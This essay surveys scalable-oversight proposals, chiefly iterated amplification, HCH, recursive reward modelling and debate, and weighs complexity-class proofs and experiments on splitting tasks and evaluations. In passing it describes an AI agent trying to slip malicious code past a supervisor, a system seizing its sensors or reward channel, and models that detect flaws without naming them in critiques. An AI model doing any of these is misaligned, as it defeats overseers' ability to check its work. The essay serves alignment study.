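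### What Leike's team thought amplification meant

Leike's team had not set out to build a version of amplification. In the same discussion, Leike said that while they were developing recursive reward modelling, they had understood amplification as something quite different, a model that copies how an expert splits up and answers questions. After consulting Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller, they called this "imitating expert reasoning" in the paper.

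Leike and colleagues use "iterated amplification" in the wide sense in their paper. They write that recursive reward modelling can count as an instance of it, with reward modelling in place of supervised or imitation learning, and they treat imitating expert reasoning as another instance. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike notes that some people classify recursive reward modelling this way and take amplification to mean the use of an AI assistant.

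In 2018, Leike doubted that the term "amplification" was so broad that it excluded anything. He understood it to cover debate, recursive reward modelling, imitating expert reasoning and even AlphaGo. It also seemed to cover factored cognition, the idea that difficult thinking can be done in many short, separate pieces.

Christiano replied that debate, at least on the face of it, does not fit the framework. He described factored cognition as a set of ways to split up reasoning, which an amplification procedure could use but which people might also study for other reasons. He did not dispute the example of AlphaGo. He had meant the framework mainly as a tool for analysis, and he thought people would probably arrive at training methods of this form without reading his work, as he believed Leike's team mostly had.

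Christiano did not explain why debate falls outside. A likely reason is that two debaters improve by arguing against each other, with no separate step in which a trained model and a person combine into a stronger teacher for the next model. But recursive reward modelling can closely resemble debate. When A₂ proposes a plan and A₁ names its largest weakness, two agents compete for a person's verdict, and Leike acknowledged the similarity. He also listed differences, including that in recursive reward modelling the person is more closely involved, the verdict need not be pass or fail, and the work is not limited to text.

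Christiano also said that he and Geoffrey Irving, lead author on the original debate paper, considered debate and iterated amplification nearly equivalent, meaning that probably either both would work or neither would. If they are right, a method outside the framework can depend on the same facts about the world as the methods inside it. The framework correctly includes recursive reward modelling, but because it also includes AlphaGo and excludes debate, inclusion is only weak evidence that methods are closely related.

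### One procedure redrawn as the other

Leike and colleagues drew recursive reward modelling as nested circles, in which each agent helps the user who trains the next one. Hubinger states the connection more exactly by redrawing it as a row of models, M₀, M₁ and M₂, as he does for iterated amplification. The agent in the largest circle becomes M₂, and the user who gives it feedback becomes Amplify(M₁), a person with help from M₁. The agent in the middle circle becomes M₁, which learns from Amplify(M₀). The only change from his drawing of imitative amplification is that the arrows between an assisted person and the next model now stand for a complete round of reward modelling instead of copying.

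The two drawings match only if the agents are the same model at successive times. Leike and colleagues also allow the agents to be entirely separate models, and Hubinger acknowledges that his drawing shows only one type of recursive reward modelling.

Using a single model makes it easier for progress on one task to improve the help available for the next. In iterated amplification, X answers both the main questions and the subquestions, so learning to answer harder questions also makes it a more useful helper. In recursive reward modelling, Leike and colleagues point out, the helper trains on a different task from the agent it helps to train. For example, A₁ summarises plots to help train A₂, which writes novels. If they are separate models, improving the novelist does not improve the critic, and A₂ can help at the next step only if somebody finds a task for A₃ that novels help to evaluate.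 If they are one model, it can learn both to write and to criticise, but somebody still has to train it in both. Hubinger's redrawing works, but it relies on the assumption of a single model to connect the tasks, whereas iterated amplification connects them by asking the same kind of question at every level.

### Different arguments for safety

Two procedures with the same loop may still need different safety arguments. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argues that if evaluation is easier than generation, an assisted person evaluating work has an advantage over a similarly smart AI system generating it. Christiano later remarked that this is fairly different from the argument for iterated amplification, which depends on HCH being good. He thought Leike's argument depends on the balance between attack and defence when a team of weak agents faces a strong one.

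Leike explained that, in practice, this balance would mean that a motivated human supervisor, helped by a system about as smart as the agent, could catch the agent if it tried to slip something harmful past them, such as malicious code. Showing that HCH gives wise answers would not establish whether the supervisor could do this, and a supervisor might catch every piece of malicious code even if HCH gave foolish advice about economics.

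The two arguments also favour different kinds of supervision. Christiano was more interested in judging proposed actions before anyone carries them out, and understood Leike to see a larger role for judging results. Overseers who judge only proposals may hold a system back once it knows more than they do about the consequences of its actions, while those who judge results may reward a system that seizes control of its sensors or of the channel that delivers its reward. Christiano did not consider either a huge problem at the time, and expected realistic systems to mix the two kinds of supervision. Developers could therefore run one loop and adjust the mix to suit either argument.

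### A shared ideal

HCH has no distillation step, so it cannot be a version of the loop. It could still be the target of both training procedures. Rohin Shah took this view when answering a question on the forum LessWrong about how the recursive proposals differ. He sorted them by what it would take to run them and by whether the system learns to do a task or to provide a good reward for another system.

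| | Does the task | Provides a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical ideal | Weak HCH, strong HCH | |
| People can run it without machine learning | Factored cognition | Factored evaluation |
| Needs machine learning | Iterated amplification | Recursive reward modelling |

Shah defined factored cognition as the hypothesis that strong HCH can solve any task, and factored evaluation as the hypothesis that strong HCH can provide a reward signal for any task. People can try out either one with a limited tree of human participants, though very inefficiently. Only the methods in the bottom row seemed to him like approaches to alignment, because only they could one day produce an aligned system efficient enough to compete with other systems.

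On this account, iterated amplification trains a model to behave like HCH with a limited depth and gradually increases the depth. Recursive reward modelling also trains agents to behave like HCH with a limited depth, but on tasks that help to evaluate the task of interest, then on tasks that help to evaluate those tasks, and so on. For the fantasy novel, the tree of people would answer "How good is this book?" by asking about the plot, the characters and the prose. The agent that writes the book would not be part of the tree. HCH could also fill the empty cell in the table if somebody asked it for a grade instead of an answer.

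Shah's classification correctly distinguishes splitting a task from splitting its evaluation, but it describes what recursive reward modelling aims for better than what optimal training would produce. When he said that iterated amplification approximates HCH, he meant the version that trains by copying, and HCH is the limit of perfect copying. The helpers in recursive reward modelling maximise rewards, so their limit is a tree that also contains models. Training does not move them towards HCH in particular unless the reward measures how close their answers are to those the assisted person would have given.

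Iterated amplification in the wide sense need not approximate HCH either, because an amplification step can work without subagents. It could give the model more facts instead of letting a person consult copies of the model. For example, a model could answer questions with a library at hand, and a second model could learn to give the same answers without the library. The process would then repeat with a larger library. This has both parts of Christiano's loop but involves no subquestions or consultation. AlphaZero's loop does call the network many times during each search, but it tends towards perfect play, which is unrelated to a person's considered judgement. HCH is the ideal for one branch of the framework, though Christiano and others have studied that branch the most.

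### Which problems each could solve

Researchers can also compare the proposals by the hardest problems each could solve after perfect training. Irving and his co-authors introduced this kind of comparison for debate, and Hubinger extended it in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*.

Complexity theory groups problems by how the effort needed to solve them grows with the length of the input, n. Polynomial growth stays below some fixed power of n, such as n². Exponential growth can reach 2ⁿ, or 2 to the power of any polynomial in n. For an input of 50 characters, n² is 2,500 and 2ⁿ is about a million billion. In the table, each class contains all the classes above it, and the last column includes Hubinger's results up to late July 2020.

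| Class | An algorithm can… | Proposals that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | solve the problem in polynomial time | Copying an unaided person |
| NP | check a proposed solution in polynomial time | |
| PSPACE | solve the problem with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Debate |
| EXP | solve the problem in exponential time | Imitative amplification with weak HCH, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
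| NEXP | check a proposed solution in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | solve the problem in some finite time | Imitative amplification with strong HCH, market making with pointers |

PSPACE lies inside EXP because a memory of m bits has only 2ᵐ possible contents. A program that runs longer than it takes to go through them all must return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever.

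In Hubinger's proofs, H is a polynomial-time algorithm that stands in for the person, and it can consult M, a trained model with unlimited abilities. A proposal reaches a class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy that makes every perfectly trained M answer correctly. H does not have to be able to verify the answer. If H knew that the training was perfect, it could trust M without checking.

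### One statement decided in two ways

A small logical statement shows how HCH and recursive reward modelling could each solve a problem in PSPACE. Let x and y each be either true or false, and consider the claim

there is an x such that, for all y, x or not-y

HCH can decide it by trying every case:

- Is there an x such that, for all y, x or not-y? *Yes, because at least one answer below is yes*
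  - If x is true, does "x or not-y" hold for all y? *Yes, because it holds in both cases*
    - Does it hold if x is true and y is true? *Yes*
    - Does it hold if x is true and y is false? *Yes*
  - If x is false, does "x or not-y" hold for all y? *No, because it fails in one case*
    - Does it hold if x is false and y is true? *No*
    - Does it hold if x is false and y is false? *Yes*

The tree has seven people, and none of them has to be clever. With 30 variables instead of two, it would have about two billion people, but each question would still be short because it only has to contain the statement and the values chosen so far. Deciding statements of this kind, with any number of variables, is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class.

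In recursive reward modelling, A₂ proposes a value for x, and A₁ replies with the value of y that it predicts will make the claim fail. The person then checks a single case. If A₂ proposes "false", A₁ can make the claim fail by replying "true", and A₂ loses. If A₂ proposes "true", the claim holds whatever A₁ replies, so training teaches A₂ to propose "true". With 30 variables, the agents would make 30 choices and the person would still check one case.

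The person does much less here than the people in the tree, because the agents do the searching, but the result depends on how well the agents choose. If A₁ mistakenly answered x = false with y = false, the claim would hold in that case and the person would approve a bad proposal. The tree of people can't fail in this way, because it examines every case instead of relying on someone to choose the right one.

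According to Leike and colleagues, each further level of recursion allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for all". They suggest that recursive reward modelling could therefore cover a very general range of tasks, since mathematicians can write practically every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternations. This is a weak argument for a practical method, because when the variables stand for whole numbers instead of true and false, no algorithm can find the right choices in every case.

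A commenter described the levels in terms of search instead. Finding the action that earns the most reward can be as hard as any problem in NP. If the reward is itself the result of such a search, finding the best action is harder still, and the difficulty rises with each level. The commenter called this analogy loose as well, because training does not find the best action at each level.

### From PSPACE to EXP

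In his May 2020 overview of proposals, Hubinger assigned approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling to the complexity class NP, and debate with cross-examination to NEXP. He thought this gap suggested that debate might be considerably more capable, but added that no real model is arbitrarily strong and that the practical difference could be very small. NP was a cautious choice for recursive reward modelling because it corresponds to a single level, in which an agent proposes a solution and the person checks it. Within two months, Hubinger had raised both amplification and recursive reward modelling to PSPACE and then to EXP.

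The proof for PSPACE in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The machine has a list of internal states and a tape of symbols. At each step it reads one symbol, may change it, moves along the tape and enters a new state. In the proof, H carries out one step and asks M for the result of the rest.

For example, take a machine that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Given the string 101, the people in HCH would proceed as follows:

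1. The person at the top starts in the state "even", reads 1, changes the state to "odd" and asks about the remaining 01.
2. The next person reads 0, stays in "odd" and asks about the remaining 1.
3. The next person reads 1, changes the state to "even" and asks about an empty string.
4. The last person sees that nothing remains and answers "yes".

Each person passes the answer back unchanged. The general proof uses induction on the number of steps left. Someone who sees that the machine has stopped gives the correct answer, and if everyone with n steps left is correct, so is anyone with n + 1. A machine for a problem in PSPACE may run for an exponential number of steps, but its tape stays short enough to fit into every question. Each person asks only one question, so the proof needs only a chain of people.

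For a problem in EXP, the tape may be far too long for anyone to read. Hubinger's later proof avoids this by having people ask about small parts of it. To find the machine's state and the symbol under its head after step i, a person asks three questions about step i − 1: what the state and the symbol under the head were, what was one cell to the left, and what was one cell to the right. The machine's rules then determine the answer. For cells further from the head, the person finds out how the machine last moved and asks what was in the same cell one step earlier.

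The questions stay short because even large numbers take few digits to write. If a machine runs for a million billion steps, a person can write the number of any step in at most 16 digits. At the top of the tree, H works out a number of steps by which the machine must have stopped, and asks for its state at that point. The tree, however, is enormous. If every answer took three questions about the step before, 20 steps would need about 3.5 billion people in the bottom row alone.

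The results for approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling follow from the result for copying, because H can rate the model's answers by how close they are to its own, which makes maximising the rating equivalent to copying. For recursive reward modelling, Hubinger considers single-step tasks and assumes that the reward model predicts H's ratings perfectly, which leads to the same objective. The answers must be short enough for H to compare them in polynomial time.

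This is a valid way to prove that recursive reward modelling can do at least as much as copying. But it requires H to produce its own answer to every question H judges, which removes the reason for using recursive reward modelling.

Strong HCH reaches R, which contains every problem that a computer can solve in finite time, however long. The proof again uses the strategy of one step per person, but people pass pointers to the tape instead of copying it into each question. Each cell has a pointer to the next, so a person can read the current cell, change it and move along without seeing the rest. The tape can then be any length, and H still does only a small amount of work.

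### Optima that no machine reaches

A reader of Hubinger's post saw a problem in results of this kind. Perfectly trained models would solve problems outside P, and in practice nobody can build a machine that does that. The existing safety arguments for these proposals are about perfectly trained models, so they do not establish that the models people could build would be safe.

The reader had to assume that PSPACE contains problems outside P, which nobody has proved. The later result for EXP does not need this assumption, because EXP provably contains problems outside P.

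Another commenter thought the objection took the proofs too literally. The polynomial-time algorithm stands in for a person, so the objection's first premise amounts to the claim that nobody can build a machine that solves problems a person cannot, which is much less plausible. P also doesn't match what people can do, because it describes how quickly effort grows as a problem gets larger, and people have limited time. They can solve small examples of some problems that are probably outside P, but they can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P.

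Hubinger accepted the gist of the objection, that arguments about the optimum do not necessarily carry over to real models, but he did not think this was bad news for the proposals. He thought it meant that researchers need to find guarantees that also hold away from the optimum. He regarded the proofs as something like analogies that suggest how powerful each proposal is in theory.

In his reply, he concedes that the proofs provide no such guarantees, which is the point that matters most for safety. The commenter who read the proofs as analogies still found them worth having, just as it is reassuring to know that a learning algorithm would work under ideal conditions before adapting it to real ones.

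### Equal reach and different mechanisms

Imitative amplification with weak HCH and recursive reward modelling appear in the same row of the table, but they may not be equally powerful. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* gives only lower bounds, so either method might exceed its bound. Adding pointers raises the bound for imitative amplification from EXP to R, while replacing copying with ratings leaves it unchanged. The bounds therefore depend more on how people pass messages than on whether they give answers or judgements, although the latter makes the largest difference in training.

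Proposals with different mechanisms also reach these classes. Market making reaches the same class as recursive reward modelling. In market making, one model predicts what a person will conclude, and another produces arguments meant to change the prediction. Debate reaches PSPACE, and so do interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover convinces a checker with limited computing power. If reaching the same class made two methods versions of one scheme, the scheme would also have to include market making, debate and interactive proofs.

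A proof is better evidence about a mechanism when it follows the way the method would work in practice. For this reason, the commenter who compared the proofs to ideal conditions preferred the original proof for debate to Hubinger's, since nobody expects any of these systems to work by simulating a Turing machine. In the original proof, two players narrow down their disagreement, which is roughly why people expect debate to reward honesty. The statement about x and y is informative for the same reason. HCH decides it by examining every case and combining the answers, while in recursive reward modelling one agent makes a choice and another looks for its weakness. On that problem, recursive reward modelling works more like debate, which Christiano placed outside his framework, than like HCH.

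## Evidence on splitting the task

The complexity proofs cover problems that come with a way to split them, because a Turing machine already works in small steps. Most hard questions don't come with one, so HCH and imitative amplification depend on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can split such questions anyway. As Ought (2018) described it, people who don't know the big picture should be able to supervise each piece.

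### Whether insight divides

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, accepts that some work splits well. A production line divides the work of making a car, and a competitive market divides the supply of interchangeable parts. But he objects that HCH needs a way to split problems in general. Each subproblem has to be split again, and one that nobody can split may block the whole answer. In the transit system example, a hundred people could share out the cost estimates. But the best idea might be for two lines to share a tunnel, and perhaps only someone with both routes in mind would notice it.

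Supporters often describe HCH as a stand-in for one person thinking for a very long time. For example, someone choosing where to live could check every neighbourhood for safety, price and a dozen other features. Many copies of that person could do the same, with each copy checking one feature of one neighbourhood and others combining the results. This works because the features are separate and easy to compare.

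Other thinking is less like a checklist. A business owner who studied law for a year might write a good contract because each thing they learned changed how they read the next. Nobody in HCH thinks for that long, and the copies share only the answers they pass on. Some supporters therefore treat the comparison as an intuition, and say that the safety argument needs only a large team of non-expert copies to match an expert. This weaker claim still requires that the contract can be split into pieces that people without legal training can handle.

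Wentworth also points to the problems of real organisations. A common reply is that economists blame much of the waste in organisations on conflicting interests, whereas copies of one person want the same things and cost nothing to hire. Wentworth answers that he saw plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who largely shared a goal.

One participant in the discussion supported him with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risk, until they agreed that each person would pay the house a fixed price per unit of risk. The price saved them from explaining in detail what each activity was worth to them. They didn't need it to prevent cheating, because they trusted one another to report honestly. The copies of one person in HCH would also have to pass such details to one another. HCH has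 unlimited labour for this, but organising that labour is itself a hard task that the copies would have to split.

Another worry is that messages spread because they are compelling, whether or not they are true. In a tree of a million copies, a lapse that affects one copy in 10,000 happens about 100 times. Some of those copies may ignore their question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. The most compelling of these replies travel furthest up the tree. This can happen when well-meaning people simply pass on what seems important to them, without the brainwashing involved in the "universal answer". One suggestion is to let the copies run experiments, whose results could eliminate some of the compelling mistakes.

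Defenders of amplification reply that a split only has to help a little, because the helpers improve with each round. Gains of 10% a round would double the model's ability in just over seven rounds. But the gains have to continue, and the reply doesn't show that hard problems can be split. If a problem depends on one idea that no subquestion brings closer, the assisted person has no advantage there, and further rounds add nothing.

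### Ought's experiments with people

Ought set out to test the hypothesis with human participants and no machine learning, and in 2018 it released two prototypes, Mosaic and Patchwork.

In the first experiments, participants split up a task and produced the answer themselves, which Ought called factored generation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the organisation's later switch to factored evaluation, in which participants split up the job of evaluating something. This was a switch from the kind of splitting needed for imitative amplification to the kind needed for recursive reward modelling. By then, more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week.

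In one of the later experiments, Ought wrote short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews, some true and some false. A claim could stand alone (depth 0) or have one or two levels of supporting claims (depths 1 and 2). Participants evaluated the arguments piece by piece, each with very little context. Ought (2020) reports that judgements at depth 0 were no better than chance, while those at depths 1 and 2 were better across a range of settings, enough to distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones.

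The result shows that people with little context can contribute something useful. But chance is a weak baseline, since anyone shown only a claim about an unfamiliar review has to guess. A harder comparison would be with someone who had read the whole review and thought about it alone. Ought called its analysis exploratory and acknowledged limitations in the method. The experiment also used arguments that somebody had already laid out in steps, so it provides little evidence about whether people can find the steps.

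Ought ended the factored evaluation experiments in late 2019. According to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, Ought then built Elicit, a tool that at first helped forecasters express their beliefs as probability distributions and track how those beliefs changed.

Human experiments of this kind can test only small trees. If each contribution takes 15 minutes, 150 hours of work a week allows 600 contributions. A single tree with five levels below the top, in which everyone asks three subquestions, would use 364 of them. Ought hoped to reach larger trees by reusing earlier answers and automating some of the splitting. An early attempt to have language models split questions reached 30% accuracy on a set of complex web questions.

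One commenter defended Ought's choice of difficult targets, such as having people solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read. Success would have supported a case for safety, but failure would not have shown that factored cognition is false, because a much larger tree might still succeed. On this view, amplification could work even if people in experiments never solved such an exercise, so the hypothesis is difficult to refute with human participants. This is a reason to look at language models, which are cheap enough to call thousands of times.

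### Summarising books in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI combined splitting with training. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, which were far too long for it to read at once. The model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained.

People supervised each step by writing summaries for the model to imitate or by comparing two of its attempts. To judge a summary of several chapters, a person could read the model's summary of each chapter instead of the chapters themselves. A reward model was trained on the comparisons, and the summariser was trained to score well on it.

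Like iterated amplification, the project splits the task, building each summary from smaller summaries of the same kind. It also trains the summarising model partly with a reward model and uses the summarising model's earlier work to help people judge its later work, as recursive reward modelling does.

People who had read the books rated the finished summaries out of seven. Summaries written by people averaged about six. The best model scored six on 5% of its summaries and five on 15%. Most of its summaries were therefore clearly worse than a person's, but splitting the task had let people supervise it without reading the books.

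Even a sensible split is likely to lose information when what matters in one piece depends on another. In the draft novel where a character dies in chapter 3 and returns in chapter 20, a model summarising chapter 3 alone might leave out the death as a minor event, and no later step could put it back.

### Models that consult other models

Later systems let the model choose how to split the task while it works. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored the user's text as a variable in a programming environment. The top-level model sees the length of the text and a short extract. It writes code to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to other models, whose answers come back as further variables.

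The researchers limited the depth of the calls, and their depths match those of HCH. At depth 0 the model has the programming environment but no helpers. At depth 1 its helpers work alone, as in HCH₁, and at depth 2 they can have helpers too. The variables serve as pointers do in strong HCH, since a model can pass on a text it has not read. One difference from HCH is that GPT-5's helpers were instances of GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, rather than copies of GPT-5.

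Zhang and colleagues tried the method on four tests. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about codebases. BrowseComp-Plus has questions that require combining information from several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model has to label nearly every entry in a long list and add up the labels. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to find all the pairs of users whose entries meet some condition. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per question in brackets.

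| | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0 (text too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

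On the first two tests, most of the gain over GPT-5 alone was already there at depth 0, where the model had no helpers but could search a text too long to read. That search ability produced the gain, so comparing depth 3 with GPT-5 alone would overstate the benefit of delegation. The evidence for delegation comes from the other two tests, in which nearly every entry matters. On OOLONG, adding helpers raised the score from 36 to 56. On OOLONG-Pairs, each further level improved the result, and depth 3 cost less on average than depth 0. Both tests are small, though, with 50 questions in OOLONG and 20 in OOLONG-Pairs.

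Qwen3-Coder, a weaker, open model, scored 43.5 on OOLONG at depth 0, 48 at depth 1 and 26 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to errors in the code that the model wrote. At depth 2 the helpers also write code, so their mistakes reach the model above them. The simple models of amplification predict this growth of errors, which here outweighed any benefit from the extra level.

The number of calls also varied widely. In the runs the researchers examined, GPT-5 made around ten calls for a simple task, and Qwen3-Coder made hundreds or thousands. In one BrowseComp-Plus run, GPT-5 had to name the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival, given 1,000 documents totalling 8.3 million tokens (word fragments). It searched them for likely keywords, found a promising article and called a helper to read it. Two more calls confirmed the answer, and the run cost about eight cents.

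An OOLONG-Pairs run shows how much of the work can be ordinary programming. Qwen3-Coder received nearly 800 general-knowledge questions, each attached to a user, and had to list pairs of users who had asked certain types. It sent the questions to helpers in batches of about 100 to be labelled by type. A few lines of code then picked out the users and generated the pairs. Only the labelling needed a language model, and each label depended on a single short question. The model later ignored the answer it had built and made more calls, which brought the cost to $1.12.

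A separate test comes closer to Wentworth's objection because its problems consist of many interdependent steps. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% with delegation at depth 1. The effect varied widely by subject. Delegation raised the score in chess from 36.6% to 93% and in logic from 53.6% to 86.7%, but lowered it in mathematics from 26% to 5.6% and in computer science from 40.4% to 11%.

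When the researchers added hints about how to split the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6%, and the scores in mathematics and computer science slightly exceeded those of GPT-5.2 working alone. So the problems could be split, and in those two subjects the model had done badly because it failed to find a good split. People could help for a while by designing splits by hand, but HCH and iterated amplification need good splits for problems that nobody has solved.

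### A million steps without an error

Small errors could ruin a long task even if it is split perfectly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested how far repetition can prevent this. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575.

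In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (six require 63 moves) but failed almost completely with more. Meyerson and colleagues instead gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. Each call received the disks' positions, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle, then returned the next move and the new positions, which went to the next call. This resembles the chain of people who simulate a Turing machine by each carrying out one step, with no tree or subquestions.

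For every move, the system collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability p, errors are independent and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), then the chance of getting all s moves right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With p at 99.9%, roughly the accuracy that the researchers measured, a small lead makes an enormous difference:

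| Lead required (k) | Chance of an error on one move | Chance of completing 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The researchers chose k = 3, and the system made every move correctly. It needed at least three answers per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. According to their formula, the cost grows only slightly faster than the number of moves. If each call made many moves instead of one, the cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call, because two long sequences rarely match and votes would rarely accumulate for any one answer. The researchers estimated that using GPT-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

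The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In a trial, the researchers ran the model twice on each of 10,000 moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few moves were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded answers that were too long or wrongly formatted, because these often came from faulty reasoning. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong. Discarding long or wrongly formatted answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

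The experiment is good evidence that splitting a task can stop errors from building up, which was one of the main doubts about HCH. Because every prompt included the strategy, it provides no evidence that the work of finding a strategy can also be split. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish this work, which they call insight, from execution, and acknowledge that they tested only execution. In a preliminary experiment, they also had models propose ways to split the multiplication of large numbers and vote on the proposals, and they describe the results as promising.

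Voting also required answers to match exactly, which they rarely do for open-ended questions. The researchers suggest that a model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but those judgements could also be wrong.

### Why a narrow view can help

HCH keeps each helper ignorant of the big picture, an apparent handicap, to make supervision easier. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this ignorance can be an advantage when a model learns how to solve problems in parts.

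The experiment compared two ways of training on the same worked examples. In one example, add(square(double(2)), 1), only the last digit of each result counts. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which counts as 6, and adding 1 gives 7. A model trained on the full record processes all this work as one long text. A recursive model uses a new instance for each subproblem. The instance that squares 4 receives only its own subproblem and the results of any instances it called, and it returns 6.

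On new problems like those in training, the recursive model needed fewer examples, but the other model caught up when it had enough. The researchers explain this with a standard result from learning theory. If a model finds a rule that fits n examples and takes L bits to describe, then with probability 1 − δ its error rate on similar problems is at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

With 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, a rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe has an error rate of at most 0.7%. A model that reads the full record can learn the same rule by first working out which part of the text is relevant. If this extra step doubled the description to 2,000 bits, the limit on the error rate would rise only to 1.4%.

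The model that read the full record failed on problems with records only modestly longer than those in training, while the recursive model stayed accurate on much longer ones. The bound doesn't cover these longer problems, because it applies only to problems of the kind seen in training. The full record contains misleading clues. If the result of an inner step happens to equal the final answer throughout the training data, a model can learn to copy that number, and it will then be wrong when the two differ. A recursive model that never sees the inner step can't learn to copy its result.

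This supports one part of factored cognition, the use of short, separate contexts, provided that the right answer to a subproblem depends only on the subproblem's own description, a condition Yang and colleagues state. Squaring 4 meets this condition, but deciding which events in chapter 3 belong in a summary of the novel does not. Similarly, a helper asked whether a bus stop is in a good place might need to know that the city plans to close the road.

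### Delegation without distillation

The recursive language models and the Towers of Hanoi system resemble HCH while they run, except that they use models in place of people. The models did not change during the main experiments, whereas iterated amplification would add a distillation step.

Zhang and colleagues did train some models, but for a different purpose. They had Qwen3-Coder attempt 750 tasks three times each as a recursive language model, with the much smaller Qwen3-8B as its helper. They removed runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, then used the remaining runs, about 1,000, to train Qwen3-8B to reproduce the steps taken at the top of the tree, such as inspecting the text and calling helpers. Its scores as a recursive language model rose by a median of 28% across the four tests, and it ran more than three times as fast.

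In the terms of the 2018 puzzles, this is much closer to training H′, which imitates how a person splits questions and combines answers, than to training X, which learns to answer questions without splitting them. The trained model still needs helpers for every long text. It also learned from a larger model, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can keep improving by learning from its own assisted work. Yang and colleagues likewise trained models to carry out the steps, using examples with correct answers at every stage.

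*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* comes closer to the full loop because its policy learns from tasks it has split up itself, though only where somebody can verify the outcomes. The book summariser learned from human judgements of a task with no single right answer, but it also still depended on splitting the task, since it had to summarise the sections before the whole book. Of these experiments, the 2018 puzzles are the clearest case of a model learning to answer directly the questions it had first answered in parts.

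Apart from the book summaries, all the model results above come from tasks with answers that a program can check. That makes success easy to measure, and some of the training depended on these checks. Zhang and colleagues could discard failed runs because the tasks came with scores. To filter a thousand attempts at a transit report the same way, someone would first have to judge which reports were good.

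## Evidence on splitting the evaluation

Recursive reward modelling depends on people judging work better with a model's help than without it. This has to stay true at higher levels, where the helpers are models that people could train only with help. The better judgements then have to produce a better policy. Most experiments have tested a single level of help and measured only how well people judged.

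### Flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI language models to criticise short answers to questions about a text. In one example, a story is set in the video game *Minecraft*, but the answer says only that it is set in a medieval kingdom. A useful critique would be that the answer should mention the game. The models learned by imitating critiques that people had written.

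The researchers then asked people to list every flaw they could find in an answer. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight critiques from the model. Because extra critiques might be wrong, some answers came from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw in them. These writers later checked whether anyone had found that flaw and which other critiques were valid.

| | Without help | With help |
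|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Help therefore led people to find more real flaws without making their critiques noticeably less reliable, but they still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The task was also fairly easy, taking at most about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for harder tasks.

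The evidence was weaker for comparisons, which reward models usually learn from. In an earlier experiment, people chose the better of two answers, and the researchers measured their accuracy against the combined verdict of five unaided people. Critiques written by people improved accuracy, but those written by the model produced only small gains that could have been due to chance. The team then moved on to the flaw-finding task. It did not train a policy on judgements from either experiment.

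### Detecting a flaw without naming it

A helper's critiques may leave out information it has about a flaw. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing between them. One used the model's estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the other, a person judged whether the model's critique of each answer was valid and how serious the flaw was.

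For summaries, using the model's estimates of quality to choose answers gave better results than using its critiques, even though a person checked the critiques. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though their mistakes were subtler, but the gap between their ability to detect flaws and their ability to explain them did not shrink as models grew.

Some of this gap may be harmless. The model might recognise the style of a writer whose answers are often flawed, which would help it predict flaws without giving it a specific flaw to point out. The gap appeared in logic puzzles, but the critiques did better than the estimates in reading comprehension and addition.

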